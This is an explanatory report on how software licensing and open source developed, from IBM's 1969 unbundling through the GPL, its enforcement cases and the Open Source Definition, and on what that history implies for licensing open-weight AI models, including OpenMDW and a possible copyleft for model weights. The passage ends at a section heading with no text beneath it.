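# Openness and corporate power in software, and what open source teaches about open-weight AI

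## What is shared when software or an AI model is released

Open-source software is software that anyone may run, study, change and pass on. Its developers publish the code and give everyone this permission in advance, usually for free. The programmer Richard Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985 to campaign for software of this kind. Since then, some companies have fought it, many now pay for it, and quite a few make money from it.

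AI companies face a similar choice. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models but keep the models on machines they control. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba let people download many of theirs. Downloadable models are usually called "open-weight", after the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The analyst firm RedMonk tracks 96 models, and its *How to Think About Open Weight Models* counts 51% of them as open in some fashion.

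People who argue about open weights often appeal to the history of open source. How far that history applies depends on what a company releases in each case, and a software release is much simpler than a model release.

### Source code and licences

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler turns this text into object code, or a binary, which holds the instructions that the processor carries out. A binary runs without the source, but it is almost unreadable to people, and making more than a small patch to it is slow and uncertain. Anyone with the source can produce the binary in minutes or hours, but reversing the process yields at best a rough reconstruction of the source, without the names and comments that explained what the code was for. A company that ships only binaries therefore lets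 its customers use a program but keeps the practical ability to change it for itself.

Copyright law is a second restriction on reuse. The owner of a program's copyright controls who may copy, change and distribute it, and a licence gives others permission to do some of those things, on conditions. Ordinary commercial licences permit use and little else. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost anything, including use inside closed products. A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a changed version to pass on the same freedoms, including access to the source code. Source-available licences let people read the code and often use it, but forbid some uses, usually selling a competing service. A company can therefore grant access to the code without permission to reuse it, or the reverse.

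### Before software was a product

People shared source code long before any movement promoted it. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, describes sharing as mostly the default for the first four decades of digital computing. Manufacturers often sent the source code along with a program because buyers were often research labs and other organisations that did much of their own programming, and because a program for one machine seldom worked on another. IBM's customers formed the group SHARE in 1955 to trade programs and documentation. The Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product* shows a button reading "Steal from your friends" from a similar group that Digital Equipment Corporation set up in 1961.

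The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985) records the recollections of two members of the IBM task force that ended this arrangement. IBM's catalogue listed programs written by its own divisions, by its branch offices for particular customers, and by the customers themselves. All of them were free, but Williams pointed out that IBM was charging for everything "in the price of the hardware".

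Antitrust law ended this. Independent software firms struggled to compete with a free library, the computer maker Control Data had sued IBM, and a Justice Department suit looked likely. In 1969 IBM "unbundled": it cut hardware prices by 3% and began charging separately for many programs. Williams was sure that IBM would have delayed this another five years if it could. IBM kept operating systems free, without licence or copyright, arguing that nobody could run the hardware without them. The programs it charged for also came with a licence. "Licensing went with pricing," Williams said, which makes sense because a company has little reason to restrict copying until it sells copies. Grad remembered that outsiders soon took some of the free programs, added a few features and sold the result as their own products.

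Unix spread for a related reason. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie wrote the operating system at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. AT&T could not sell it because a 1956 antitrust settlement kept the company out of the computer business. The settlement also required AT&T to license its inventions. Cole (2018), in *UNIX*, recalls from student days at Carnegie Mellon that a university paid $150 for a tape of the full source code and got no support. Users said AT&T had "abandoned" the code at the customer's front door, so they helped one another. To exchange code, one site sent the other a photocopy of the signature page of its AT&T licence, and after that they could share code easily.

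Cole regards this as open source before the name existed, which seems too generous. Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices* describes a university licence from December 1974 that allowed only educational and academic use. The university could not disclose the software, or even the "methods and concepts" in it, to anyone except employees and students who needed it. Sesow, who bought a university licence in 1979, writes in *Source for UNIX* (1991) that the price then was $230 for a university and $20,000 for a business. By 1991, Sesow had heard of a price of $100,000. Unix was cheap and readable for licensees, but AT&T decided who could get a licence.

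### How the code closed

After unbundling put a price on programs, IBM still shipped source code for most if not all of its mainframe software until 1983, according to a SHARE member's Usenet post, *IBM policies on distribution of "source"*. The member was in the audience that year when IBM announced its move to "object code only". In place of source code, IBM offered "user exits", fixed points where customers could attach their own code, so customers could extend a program only where IBM had provided for it. According to the programme for SHARE's *Session S987* (1988), IBM wanted to protect its trade secrets and keep customers' programmers from modifying its software, while customers wanted the source to make up for shoddy documentation and to modify the software as they saw fit.

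In the new home computer market, software developers had no hardware sales to cover the cost of programming. In *An Open Letter to Hobbyists*, Gates (1976) objected to people copying the version of BASIC that he and Paul Allen had developed for the Altair, and asked who would write good software for hobbyists if such copying continued. Meanwhile, AT&T tightened its Unix licence, and by the mid-1980s dozens of manufacturers were selling their own versions of Unix. Cole concedes that many students using those newer machines found the source code hard to get. By then, Stallman had begun the GNU project to create a free replacement for Unix.

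Code that many people had shared under vague terms also turned out to be a legal risk. The University of California, Berkeley, had extended Unix for years and had been removing AT&T's code so that it could distribute the rest freely. AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued in 1992. Salus (2015), in *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars*, reports that the settlement of January 1994 removed three files out of 18,000. By then the case had slowed the free descendants of Berkeley's system for nearly two years, and systems based on Linux, a newer free kernel, had drawn support away from them. The term "open source" dates only from 1998.

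### What a model consists of

A current AI model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random. The training code takes examples from the training data, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, has the network predict the answer, and then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. After enough repetitions, the developers stop and keep the resulting weights. Running the finished model is called inference. Fine-tuning means training it further on new data to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost.

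OpenAI reported in 2018 that the initial training of its first GPT model took a month on eight GPUs, graphics chips that do the necessary arithmetic quickly, with a few thousand books as data. Adapting the trained model to a new task was quick. OpenAI released the model so that others could skip the initial training, and that is still the basic attraction of open weights.

Weights fall somewhere between a binary and source code. Like a binary, they can be run, but nobody can simply read them to see why they produce a given output. They are a much better starting point for changes than a binary, because fine-tuning works directly on the weights and the original developers use the same method. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, makes a similar division in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). With the weights, people can run a model on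 their own hardware, choose another company to host it, or fine-tune it on private data, but they cannot fully study it. Researchers using Olmo, a model whose developer Ai2 also publishes the training data and snapshots from during training, added new information to the data and watched the model memorise and forget it, which they could not have done with only the finished weights. James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, dismissively calls weights alone "open distribution" in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026).

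The law is also less clear. RedMonk notes that it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all. If it does not, licences that rely on copyright have no legal basis, and developers would depend on contracts such as terms of service, which generally bind only the people who agree to them.

### Early models, and the turn to selling access

Researchers were sharing trained models before selling them was much of a business. RedMonk dates the practice to 2012 and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI. According to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Alex Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia cards in a bedroom at his parents' house. Google later bought the team's company. The original source code, however, came out only in March 2025, after five years of negotiation, and many of the "AlexNet" repositories online are recreations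 from the published paper.

The evidence for 2014 is firmer. *Caffe* (2014), the paper on a toolkit for building neural networks, lists a trained AlexNet among the models on offer. The toolkit's code had a permissive licence, but the trained models were for academic and non-commercial use only. So the practice of licensing weights more strictly than the code around them is about as old as sharing weights.

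OpenAI released GPT-1 with its weights in 2018. In February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI withheld the dataset, training code and weights for fear of misuse, which was the first prominent refusal to release such materials. It then released progressively larger versions, reaching the full-size model after nine months.

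With GPT-3, OpenAI instead kept the weights and sold access through an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends text to OpenAI's machines and gets text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, the models were so expensive to run that few besides large companies could have used the weights, and the company could cut off misuse, whereas nobody can recall a released model. RedMonk suspects that the industry also turned to closed models to create scarcity it could sell, and OpenAI did list revenue first. Even so, Meta released its Llama models from 2023, and OpenAI itself published open weights again in 2025.

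### Software and models side by side

The costs below are rough, and for models they vary enormously with size. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 1,900 times as many as GPT-2. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory requires eighteen 80-gigabyte data-centre GPUs. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that highly capable models cost "hundreds of millions of dollars or more" to create.

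| To do this | Software | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | The binary and a computer; almost free once one has the machine | The weights and enough GPU memory; from a laptop for a small model to a room-sized budget of servers for the largest |
| Change it | The source code; programmers' time | The weights, some new data and GPUs; a small fraction of the training cost |
| Understand it | The source code; time to read it | The weights, training code and training data; long research, with partial results |
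| Make it again from scratch | With the source, a compiler and minutes or hours; without it, often years of rewriting | The training code, the data and the computing power; a month on eight GPUs for GPT-1, hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model by 2024, according to OpenAI |

For software, a single release of source code covers every row at little cost. A company that releases only a model's weights covers the first two rows and withholds most of the other two. Even if it published everything, few outsiders could afford the last one.

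Sharing code can be worthwhile even when the hardware needed to run it is expensive. Cole puts the price of a machine that could barely run Unix in 1977 at $50,000 to $150,000, hundreds of times the price of the Unix tape, yet the code spread. Computers then became cheap enough for individuals to own. The same is less certain for AI models, because the largest ones keep growing while chips improve.

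### Corporate power

In the rest of this report, corporate power means a company's ability to decide what others may run, change, charge for or build next. IBM used this power in 1983, when its customers kept the right to run its programs but lost the means to edit them. The non-commercial terms on Caffe's models limited what others could charge for. OpenAI's API gave the company a say in nearly all of these decisions. In 2020, OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could go live, and it could end access afterwards.

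The definition applies whether a company uses such power well or badly, for example to stop harassment or spam, or to shut out a competitor. Landay of Stanford HAI worries that so few companies hold this power, since they would decide who gets access to the best models and at what price.

### Timeline

- **1969:** IBM begins to charge for many programs separately from its computers.
- **1974:** Universities obtain Unix source code from AT&T for a $150 fee.
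- **1983:** IBM announces "object code only" distribution; Stallman announces the GNU project.
- **1985:** Stallman founds the Free Software Foundation.
- **1998:** Free-software advocates adopt the term "open source".
- **2018:** OpenAI releases GPT-1 with its weights.
- **2019:** OpenAI withholds GPT-2 in February and releases the full-size model in November.
- **2020:** OpenAI sells access to GPT-3 through an API and keeps the weights.
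- **2023:** Meta releases the first Llama models.
- **2024:** The Open Source Initiative defines Open Source AI; DeepSeek releases the weights of a strong model in December.
- **2026:** Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, and US officials float a ban on American companies using Chinese models.

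## Copyleft: a licence that obliges companies to share

Richard Stallman worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose programmers had written their own operating system and shared its code freely. In the early 1980s a start-up hired most of them away, and the lab's newer computers came with systems whose code nobody could see without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Stallman had already encountered such an agreement. The lab's new Xerox printer often jammed, and he wanted to change its software to alert the people waiting for their pages. Xerox supplied no source code, and a researcher at Carnegie Mellon who had a copy had promised not to share it.

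In September 1983 Stallman announced GNU, short for "GNU's Not Unix", a complete Unix-compatible system that everyone would be free to copy. In March 1985 he published *The GNU Manifesto*, which rests on the moral claim that people who like a program ought to share it with others who like it. It says that software sellers who forbid this want to "divide the users and conquer them". It also takes up the question Gates had put to hobbyists nine years earlier of who would write software that anyone could copy. Stallman suggested that programmers could sell teaching and support or live on a tax on computers, and that they would probably earn less than before.

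The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded that October, paid programmers to write parts of GNU and sold tapes of the results. Stallman had been charging $150 for a tape of the text editor GNU Emacs, which happens to be what AT&T had charged universities for Unix. "Free" never referred to the price. The foundation defines free software by four freedoms, which it numbers from zero:

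- Freedom 0: to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on changed copies.

Freedoms 1 and 3 are hard to exercise without the source code, so the definition requires access to it. A company may charge whatever it likes for a copy, but it cannot stop the buyer from giving copies away.

### How the GPL works

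Stallman could have given up copyright in GNU altogether. The X Window System, graphics software for Unix that MIT released under a permissive licence, showed what would probably have followed. Computer makers added X to their own versions of Unix and shipped only the binaries, so most people who used X got none of the freedoms that MIT had granted. Stallman wanted GNU's freedoms to reach every user, including those who got the software from a company that would rather not pass them on. The GNU General Public License (GPL), first published in 1989, uses copyright to do this:

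1. Copyright law forbids people to copy, change or distribute a program without the owner's permission.
2. The GPL gives everyone that permission, on the condition that whoever distributes the program, changed or not, does so under the GPL and supplies the source code or a written offer of it.
3. Distribution triggers the condition. Running the program, or changing it in private, does not.
4. A distributor who breaks the condition loses the permission, and further copies infringe copyright.

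Nobody has to accept the GPL, but a company that rejects it has no other permission to distribute the program, so never having signed it is no defence. Version 2, from 1991, defines source code as the "preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", so a company cannot comply by supplying code it has deliberately made unreadable. It must also supply the scripts that control compiling and installing.

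In June 2003 the programmer Andrew Miklas told the Linux developers' mailing list that the WRT54G home router contained Linux, which is under GPL version 2, and that its maker, Linksys, offered no source code. Cisco bought Linksys that year for about $500 million. Linksys had not written most of the software, which came through its chip supplier, Broadcom, but the licence still applied because Linksys was distributing the copies. It could stop selling the router, write a replacement for Linux, or publish the source code. Under pressure from the FSF and Linux developers it published the code, though the driver for the wireless chip remained a binary.

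Volunteers used the code to start OpenWrt, a replacement operating system that now runs on routers from many manufacturers. The FSF sued Cisco in 2008 over other Linksys products, and Cisco settled by appointing a compliance director and making a donation. By then Linksys had moved the standard WRT54G to a closed operating system that needed less memory, and was selling a Linux version separately to enthusiasts. The GPL forced Cisco to release code it had meant to keep to itself, but could not make Cisco keep using that code.

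### What courts have enforced

Most GPL disputes end without a court ruling, as the first Linksys one did. But a Munich court upheld the licence in 2004, in a case that the Linux developer Harald Welte brought against Sitecom, another router maker. The leading case in the United States, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, concerned software for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen, a physicist, ran a project that published the software under the Artistic License, an older open-source licence that requires people who distribute changed copies to credit the authors and mark their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied files from the project into a commercial product and did neither.

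The trial court thought this was at most a breach of contract. That would have left Jacobsen with very little, since contract law mainly compensates people for lost money and Jacobsen gave the software away. In 2008 a federal appeals court held instead that the licence's terms were conditions on the permission, so a distributor who ignored them was infringing copyright, and the owner could ask a court to stop the distribution. Katzer later settled for $100,000. The Artistic License is barely a copyleft licence, but the GPL depends on the same reasoning.

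Jacobsen and Welte owned copyright in the code they sued over. The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a New York non-profit, is trying to establish that an ordinary customer can sue too. From 2018 it bought televisions made by Vizio, which now belongs to Walmart, found GPL software in them and asked for the source code. According to heise online's *TV Software*, everything Vizio sent was incomplete or would not compile, and PPC Land counts six failed attempts. SFC sued for breach of contract in California in October 2021, seeking the source code but no money. It argues that Vizio made a contract with the programmers when it used their code, and that the contract is meant to benefit people who buy the televisions.

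Vizio replied that the GPL is purely a copyright licence, which would put the dispute in federal court. A federal judge rejected this argument and returned the case to California state court in May 2022, as reported in LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts*. In December 2023 the state court held that copyright law does not displace the contract claim. The court let the question of whether buyers can enforce the GPL go forward without deciding it, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024), although some reports treated the decision as a ruling that they can.

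In December 2025, FOSS Force (2025) reported a tentative ruling that Vizio owes the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) source code. Later that month the judge ruled for Vizio on a narrower point. *What the Vizio Ruling Means for Open Source and General Public License*, published by Today's General Counsel, explains that GPL version 2 obliges a company to provide code that people can modify and use elsewhere, but not to make sure that the modified code will run on the original television. SFC still maintains that buyers are owed the installation scripts. When the court set a jury trial for 10 August 2026, it had not yet decided whether Vizio must hand over complete source code or whether a buyer can demand it.

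### Three gaps and two new licences

Companies found several legal ways to use GPL software without publishing their changes. The simplest is not to distribute the software. Google ran its data centres on Linux, and its engineer Mike Waychison told other Linux developers in 2009 that it maintained about 1,200 patches of its own on top of the public version. Google had no duty to release any of them, but it had a practical reason to, because fitting the private patches onto each new version of Linux was slow and unpleasant work for its engineers.

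A web company can let millions of people use a modified GPL program without giving any of them a copy, because the program runs on the company's machines and users only send requests and get results back. The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) covers this case. The web company Affero published the first version in 2002, and the FSF published its own in 2007. Anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the modified source code. A company that runs the program unmodified has no additional obligation to its users.

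TiVo, which made digital video recorders, found the third gap. It published the source code of the Linux version in its recorders, as the GPL required, but the recorders would not run software without TiVo's digital signature. Owners could change the code but not run the changed version on their recorders. GPL version 3, also from 2007, requires manufacturers of consumer products to supply whatever is needed to install changed versions, including keys. Linus Torvalds, who began Linux, disliked this rule and thought a licence should govern the code, not the hardware. Linux, the most widely used copyleft program, stayed on version 2, so the strongest copyleft terms do not cover it. This is also why the Vizio judge could rule as she did.

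### The drift to permissive licences

Stricter licences gave companies more reason to avoid copyleft. Google's published policy is that AGPL code "MUST NOT be used at Google", and employees need authorisation even to install an AGPL program on a work laptop. Google delivers nearly everything it makes over a network, and it worries that the AGPL's duty to publish might spread to its own code wherever that code connects to AGPL code. Many lawyers think this overstates the risk, but a company can avoid the question by banning the licence. The database company MongoDB decided that the AGPL was too weak against cloud providers and replaced it in 2018 with its own stricter licence, the SSPL.

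Apple seems to have made a similar decision about GPL version 3, though it has never explained its reasons in much detail. For years it shipped the last release of the Bash command shell under version 2, then changed its default to a permissively licensed shell. It also invested heavily in LLVM and Clang, permissive alternatives to GNU's compiler.

WhiteSource, which checks companies' software for licence problems, found that 41% of the open-source packages it examined in 2012 had permissive licences. By 2021 the figure was 78%. Such counts exaggerate the change somewhat, because a ten-line JavaScript package counts as much as Linux, and JavaScript programmers mostly use permissive licences by default. Still, GitHub reported that 45% of its licensed projects used the permissive MIT licence in 2015, about twice the share of GPL versions 2 and 3 together.

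Some projects changed licences for reasons other than pleasing companies. In *OSI approved the curl license*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that the download tool curl started under the GPL and switched in 1998 to the Mozilla licence, a milder copyleft. The Mozilla licence was considered incompatible with the GPL, which caused trouble for some users, so the project added MIT as an option in 2001 and dropped the Mozilla licence a year later. Copyleft licences are often incompatible with one another because each requires the combined program to carry its own terms.

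Enforcement may add to the drift. In *Vizio lawsuit part 2*, Villa (2024) warned that a win for SFC could be a Pyrrhic victory for the GPL because of how companies would respond to a more powerful licence. That seems plausible given what happened with the AGPL. But if nobody enforces a copyleft licence, companies can in practice treat it as a permissive one.

### Does copyright cover weights?

The GPL relies on copyright law's ban on copying without permission, and in the United States the case for applying copyright to model weights looks weak. The Supreme Court held in 1991, in a dispute over telephone directories, that copyright requires some creative choice, not just hard work. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that the author must be human. The training process sets all the weights, so nobody chooses their individual values. Colagioia (2026), in *For Approval*, a thread on the Open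 Source Initiative's licence-review list, describes a model as "the two archetypal categories of thing that can't get a copyright". Colagioia does not write as a lawyer, and one counterargument is that developers choose and weight the training data with some care, and courts do protect creative selection. But that protection might cover only the collection of data, not the weights produced from it. The case for copyright is stronger in Britain, where the law gives copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever arranged for their creation, although the government has considered repealing the rule.

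Courts have differed on whether AI models contain copies of the copyrighted works they were trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while a London court held the same month that the image model Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training photographs. If the Munich view prevails, a developer might own no copyright in its weights while songwriters own some rights over the copies inside them.

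A developer without copyright could still use a contract, as SFC is trying to do against Vizio for other reasons, but contracts are easier to get around. Suppose a company downloads a model under terms that oblige it to share improvements, then breaks those terms by passing the weights to a second company with no terms attached. A copyright owner could stop both companies, but a developer with only a contract can sue the first and may have no claim against the second, which never agreed to anything.

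### Source code and derivatives of a model

Even if copyright clearly applied, the drafter of a copyleft licence for models would have to decide what companies must share. Taken literally, the GPL's "preferred form" for making changes would mean the weights, since developers fine-tune those directly, and anyone who releases weights would already have released the source. But a developer who wants to remove a bias that came from the training data, or change the network's design, needs the data and the training code. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that the software analogy fails here because an AI system has many parts, including data, code, weights and system prompts, and each can be open to a different degree. The Linux Foundation used to advise separate licences for separate parts, and its framework puts weights under licences written for data, as Caldeira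 (2025) describes in *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW*.

Copyleft also has to cover what other people make from the model. Copyright law calls a work based on an earlier one a derivative work, and making one requires permission from the earlier work's owner. The easiest case is a fully fine-tuned model, which begins as a copy of the original weights and usually stays close to them. If the original is under copyright, the new version probably needs permission. Many developers, however, fine-tune by training a small add-on called an adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged. They can publish the adapter by itself, with none of the original weights in it, and users combine it with the original model themselves. Programmers have argued for decades about whether plug-ins for GPL programs are derivative works, and adapters raise much the same question, with less law available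 to answer it.

Distillation probably escapes copyleft. The new model is trained on the old one's answers and copies none of its weights, and copyright protects only how an author expressed a work, not what the work does. That is why, as RedMonk notes, companies that object to distillation generally accuse their rivals of breaking terms of service. A rough equivalent in software is the clean-room rewrite, in which programmers reproduce what a program does without looking at its code. Distillation can be much quicker than such a rewrite, which would take years for Linux.

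### OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other company-backed projects, has chosen not to attempt copyleft for models. In 2025 it released OpenMDW, a permissive licence for models and everything that comes with them, followed by version 1.1 in May 2026. Dolan, who runs the foundation's legal programmes, submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) on 13 August 2026. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) explained that researchers had found it hard to work out which licence to use for each part of a release, and that the usual software licences leave weights, data and outputs unclear.

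OpenMDW works whether or not model weights are covered by copyright. It gives users permission under whatever copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights turn out to exist. Anyone who redistributes the model must keep the licence and the notices. The licence does not restrict outputs, so users may distil the model into another one, and a company can fine-tune it and keep the result closed. If weights have no copyright, users of a permissive licence like this lose nothing, but a copyleft licence would have no means of enforcement.

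NVIDIA uses version 1.1 of OpenMDW for 19 models, and IBM and ByteDance have used version 1.0. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, published on the licence's own website, cross (2026) counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers by the end of August.

OSI's reviewers objected mainly to a clause about lawsuits. Anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses the licence, unless the other side sued first. A newspaper that built a product on an OpenMDW model and then found its own articles in the training data published with the model would have to choose between keeping the product and suing. Smith (2026) pointed out in the same thread that GPL version 3 already ends a user's copyright permission if the user brings a patent claim. But Phipps (2026) knew of no approved licence in which a copyright claim had that effect. Dolan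 offered one, the OCLC Research licence. I think a critic could fairly argue that the precedent matters less than the difference between the two kinds of claim, since a patent holder may threaten everyone who uses a program, while a copyright holder may only be complaining that the model contains stolen work.

A second dispute was about a paragraph that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the model. If that is a duty rather than just a warning, nobody could fulfil it for a model trained on much of the internet. The lawyer Chestek (2026) would not recommend the licence because of the "potential for termination at the licensor's whim". The foundation offered to publish a clarification, but models already released keep their original licence text.

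OSI's board votes on such licences after its licence committee makes a recommendation. The Open Source Initiative's *2026-05-22 Board Meeting* (2026) records four rejections at that meeting. The board had not decided on OpenMDW by early September 2026, when RedMonk thought the objections might still prevent its approval.

### Should there be a copyleft for models?

In the same review, Chestek says that software freedom means being able to do anything with the software, and that a few conditions are acceptable because they indirectly help the shared stock of software grow. By this test, copyleft is acceptable when it brings in more code than it discourages people from contributing.

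There is a decent argument for copyleft in models. Google had a selfish reason to send its Linux patches back, because it would otherwise have to keep refitting them to new versions. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model has no such reason. When a better base model comes out, the company reruns its fine-tuning on the new one, and sharing the old weights would not have saved it any work. So permissive licences, which have served software quite well, may bring in far fewer contributions for models. Publishing the weights would also take little effort, since the company already has the file.

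The benefit to the public is less certain. Maintainers can merge patches from a hundred companies into one version of Linux. Techniques for merging fine-tuned models are crude by comparison, and a hundred fine-tuned versions of a model mostly remain separate. The data and training methods would often be more useful than the weights, but companies would resist sharing them much more strongly, and some could not do so lawfully. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records might expose those patients even by publishing only the weights, because models can memorise their training data.

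A model copyleft would also need something like the AGPL's network clause from the start. An inference provider can fine-tune a model and sell access to it without distributing a copy, so a condition that applied only on distribution would not cover much of the commercial use. Companies with policies like Google's would presumably ban such a licence, and they could easily do so while comparable models are available under MIT or Apache 2.0. Linksys had no comparable permissively licensed alternative to Linux when it needed an operating system for a cheap router. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* quotes Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, on the legal risk that unfamiliar, restrictive model licences already create.

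A developer with a clearly better model could still impose sharing terms by contract, at least on large companies that sign agreements and have something to lose in court. Moonshot, an open-weight developer, attached restrictions to a strong model in its licence for Kimi K3. But most companies in that position would ask for money instead of improvements.

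## Who decides what counts as open

In most countries, no law clearly forbids a company from calling its model open source while restricting what others may do with it. The main obstacle is a definition that a handful of programmers adopted in February 1998, after Netscape surprised them by announcing that it would release its browser's source code.

Netscape had made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, and Microsoft was taking its market by giving Internet Explorer away. On 22 January 1998 Netscape made its own browser free and promised to publish the source code of the next version. Little income was still at stake. According to the press release, reprinted in *Anyone remember this?* (Baker, 2008), browser sales had fallen from about 45% of revenue at the end of 1996 to 13% a year later. Netscape hoped that outside programmers would improve the browser, and that more users would mean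 more customers for its server software and website.

Netscape's chief executive credited "The Cathedral and the Bazaar", an essay by the programmer Eric Raymond that tried to explain how thousands of loosely organised contributors had made something as good as Linux. The company brought Raymond to California to help with the licence. In *The Revenge of the Hackers*, Raymond (1999) describes worrying that if Netscape failed, businesses would dismiss free software for another decade.

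### The new name

Christine Peterson ran the Foresight Institute, a think tank concerned with nanotechnology and AI, which saw free software as a promising route to better computer security. *How I coined the term 'open source'* (Peterson, 2018) describes how newcomers thought "free" referred to price, and how the usual explanation turned into a conversation about beer. She came up with "open source software" between meetings in the week of Raymond's visit. A friend in public relations thought "open" was overused, and Peterson agreed but had no better term.

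Peterson was not a programmer and doubted that a room of programmers would take a new name from her. So at a strategy meeting at VA Research, which sold Linux computers, her ally Todd Anderson used the phrase "open source" while talking about something else. A few minutes later another person used it too, apparently without noticing, and by the end of the meeting Raymond was backing it. Peterson dates the meeting to 5 February and most other accounts to 3 February; *History of the Open Source effort* (Raymond, 1998) gives both dates. The software company Caldera had advertised an "open source code model" for DOS in 1996, but nobody had built a movement on the words.

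Peterson wanted to clear up a confusion. Raymond thought the old name had done worse damage, because managers associated it with communism and hostility to intellectual property. He conceded that the association was unfair to the Free Software Foundation but said that this made no difference. He wanted "in effect a marketing campaign", aimed at chief executives instead of engineers, at the Fortune 500, and at the newspapers their executives read. Linus Torvalds endorsed the new name within a day or so, and Netscape was using it before the end of the month.

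Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) in late February. Perens had written the guidelines for deciding which licences were acceptable in Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux. He removed the references to Debian, and the result became the Open Source Definition.

### Stallman's objection, and Morozov's

Richard Stallman considered adopting the term "open source" but decided against it. In *It's Still Free Software*, Stallman (1998) granted that "free software" was ambiguous but thought "open source" was worse. "Free software" has two natural meanings, and people have to learn which one its advocates intend. The only natural meaning of "open source" is that you can get the source code, which is not the intended meaning. For example, anyone could read the source code of Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs, but Stallman considered its licence non-free.

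He also thought the campaign would attract people who chose programs for their price and reliability. They would switch to a proprietary program when it was cheaper or more reliable, unless somebody had taught them to value the freedom itself.

He soon turned out to be right about the ambiguity. On 7 April the publisher Tim O'Reilly, whose company sold manuals for Linux and similar software, gathered leading developers in Palo Alto, where they voted for the new name. O'Reilly's *Open Source Pioneers Meet in Historic Summit* (1998) reports that they defined it as "software whose source code is available" so that users can customise or extend it. Qt would have counted as open source under that definition. The list of attendees does not include Stallman.

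In *The Meme Hustler* (2013), the critic Evgeny Morozov called all this a coup. He wrote that business-minded developers split from Stallman and brought in O'Reilly to help them rebrand, and that O'Reilly invited people who would vote as they wanted. Morozov's deeper complaint is that the new name shifted attention from Stallman's question of what rights users should have to innovation and the right of developers to offer their work on whatever terms they liked, which O'Reilly defended. O'Reilly also had manuals and conferences to sell. In *The Punditocracy of Unelected Technocrats* (2013), the free-software advocate Bradley Kuhn urged readers to finish Morozov's essay and counted O'Reilly among the movement's "spin doctors".

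The usual reply is that the new name won over companies that the old one could not. By the end of July 1998, IBM had announced that it would sell and support the Apache web server, and the database companies Oracle and Informix had promised versions for Linux. It is hard to tell how much of this the name caused. Linux was improving quickly anyway, and O'Reilly himself said the press had paid little attention until Netscape's announcement.

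I think a better reply is that the rebranding did not change users' rights. Perens says on his website that he sent Stallman the Debian guidelines and that Stallman answered, "this is a good definition of Free Software". The FSF also counts nearly every licence that OSI approves as free. The campaign changed the reasons people gave for wanting those rights, which is roughly what Stallman and Morozov objected to. Perens later objected too. A year after announcing the new term, he published *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again* (1999) and left OSI.

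### The ten conditions

The Open Source Definition is a test for licences. It had nine conditions in 1998, and OSI added the tenth in 2004:

1. **Free redistribution.** Anyone may give away or sell copies without paying a royalty.
2. **Source code.** The program comes with its source code, or people can easily get it.
3. **Derived works.** People may change the program and distribute the result under the same terms.
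4. **Integrity of the author's source code.** The licence may require changed versions to carry a different name, or to keep the changes separate from the original.
5. **No discrimination against persons or groups.**
6. **No discrimination against fields of endeavour.**
7. **Distribution of the licence.** Everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights without signing anything further.
8. **Not specific to a product.** The rights survive when someone takes the program out of a larger package.
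9. **No restriction on other software.** The licence cannot dictate terms for unrelated programs on the same disk.
10. **Technology-neutral.** The licence cannot depend on, for example, a user clicking a button.

Companies most often want to breach the fifth and sixth criteria. A company that gives code away would like to exclude its largest competitors, which the fifth forbids, or to prohibit commercial use or a rival service, which the sixth forbids. Under the fifth, a licence may not even incorporate American export restrictions, though it may remind users that they exist, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*.

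The sixth also rules out restrictions with better motives. In the early 2000s, the programmer Douglas Crockford released some widely used code on the condition that people use it "for Good, not Evil". Debian rejected the licence, and Crockford has said that IBM's lawyers asked for special permission. A company that uses thousands of programs cannot check for each one whether its business counts as evil or as competition. Much of the practical value of open source to a large company is that its lawyers can approve a licence once and don't have to review it again.

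### Policing a name that nobody owns

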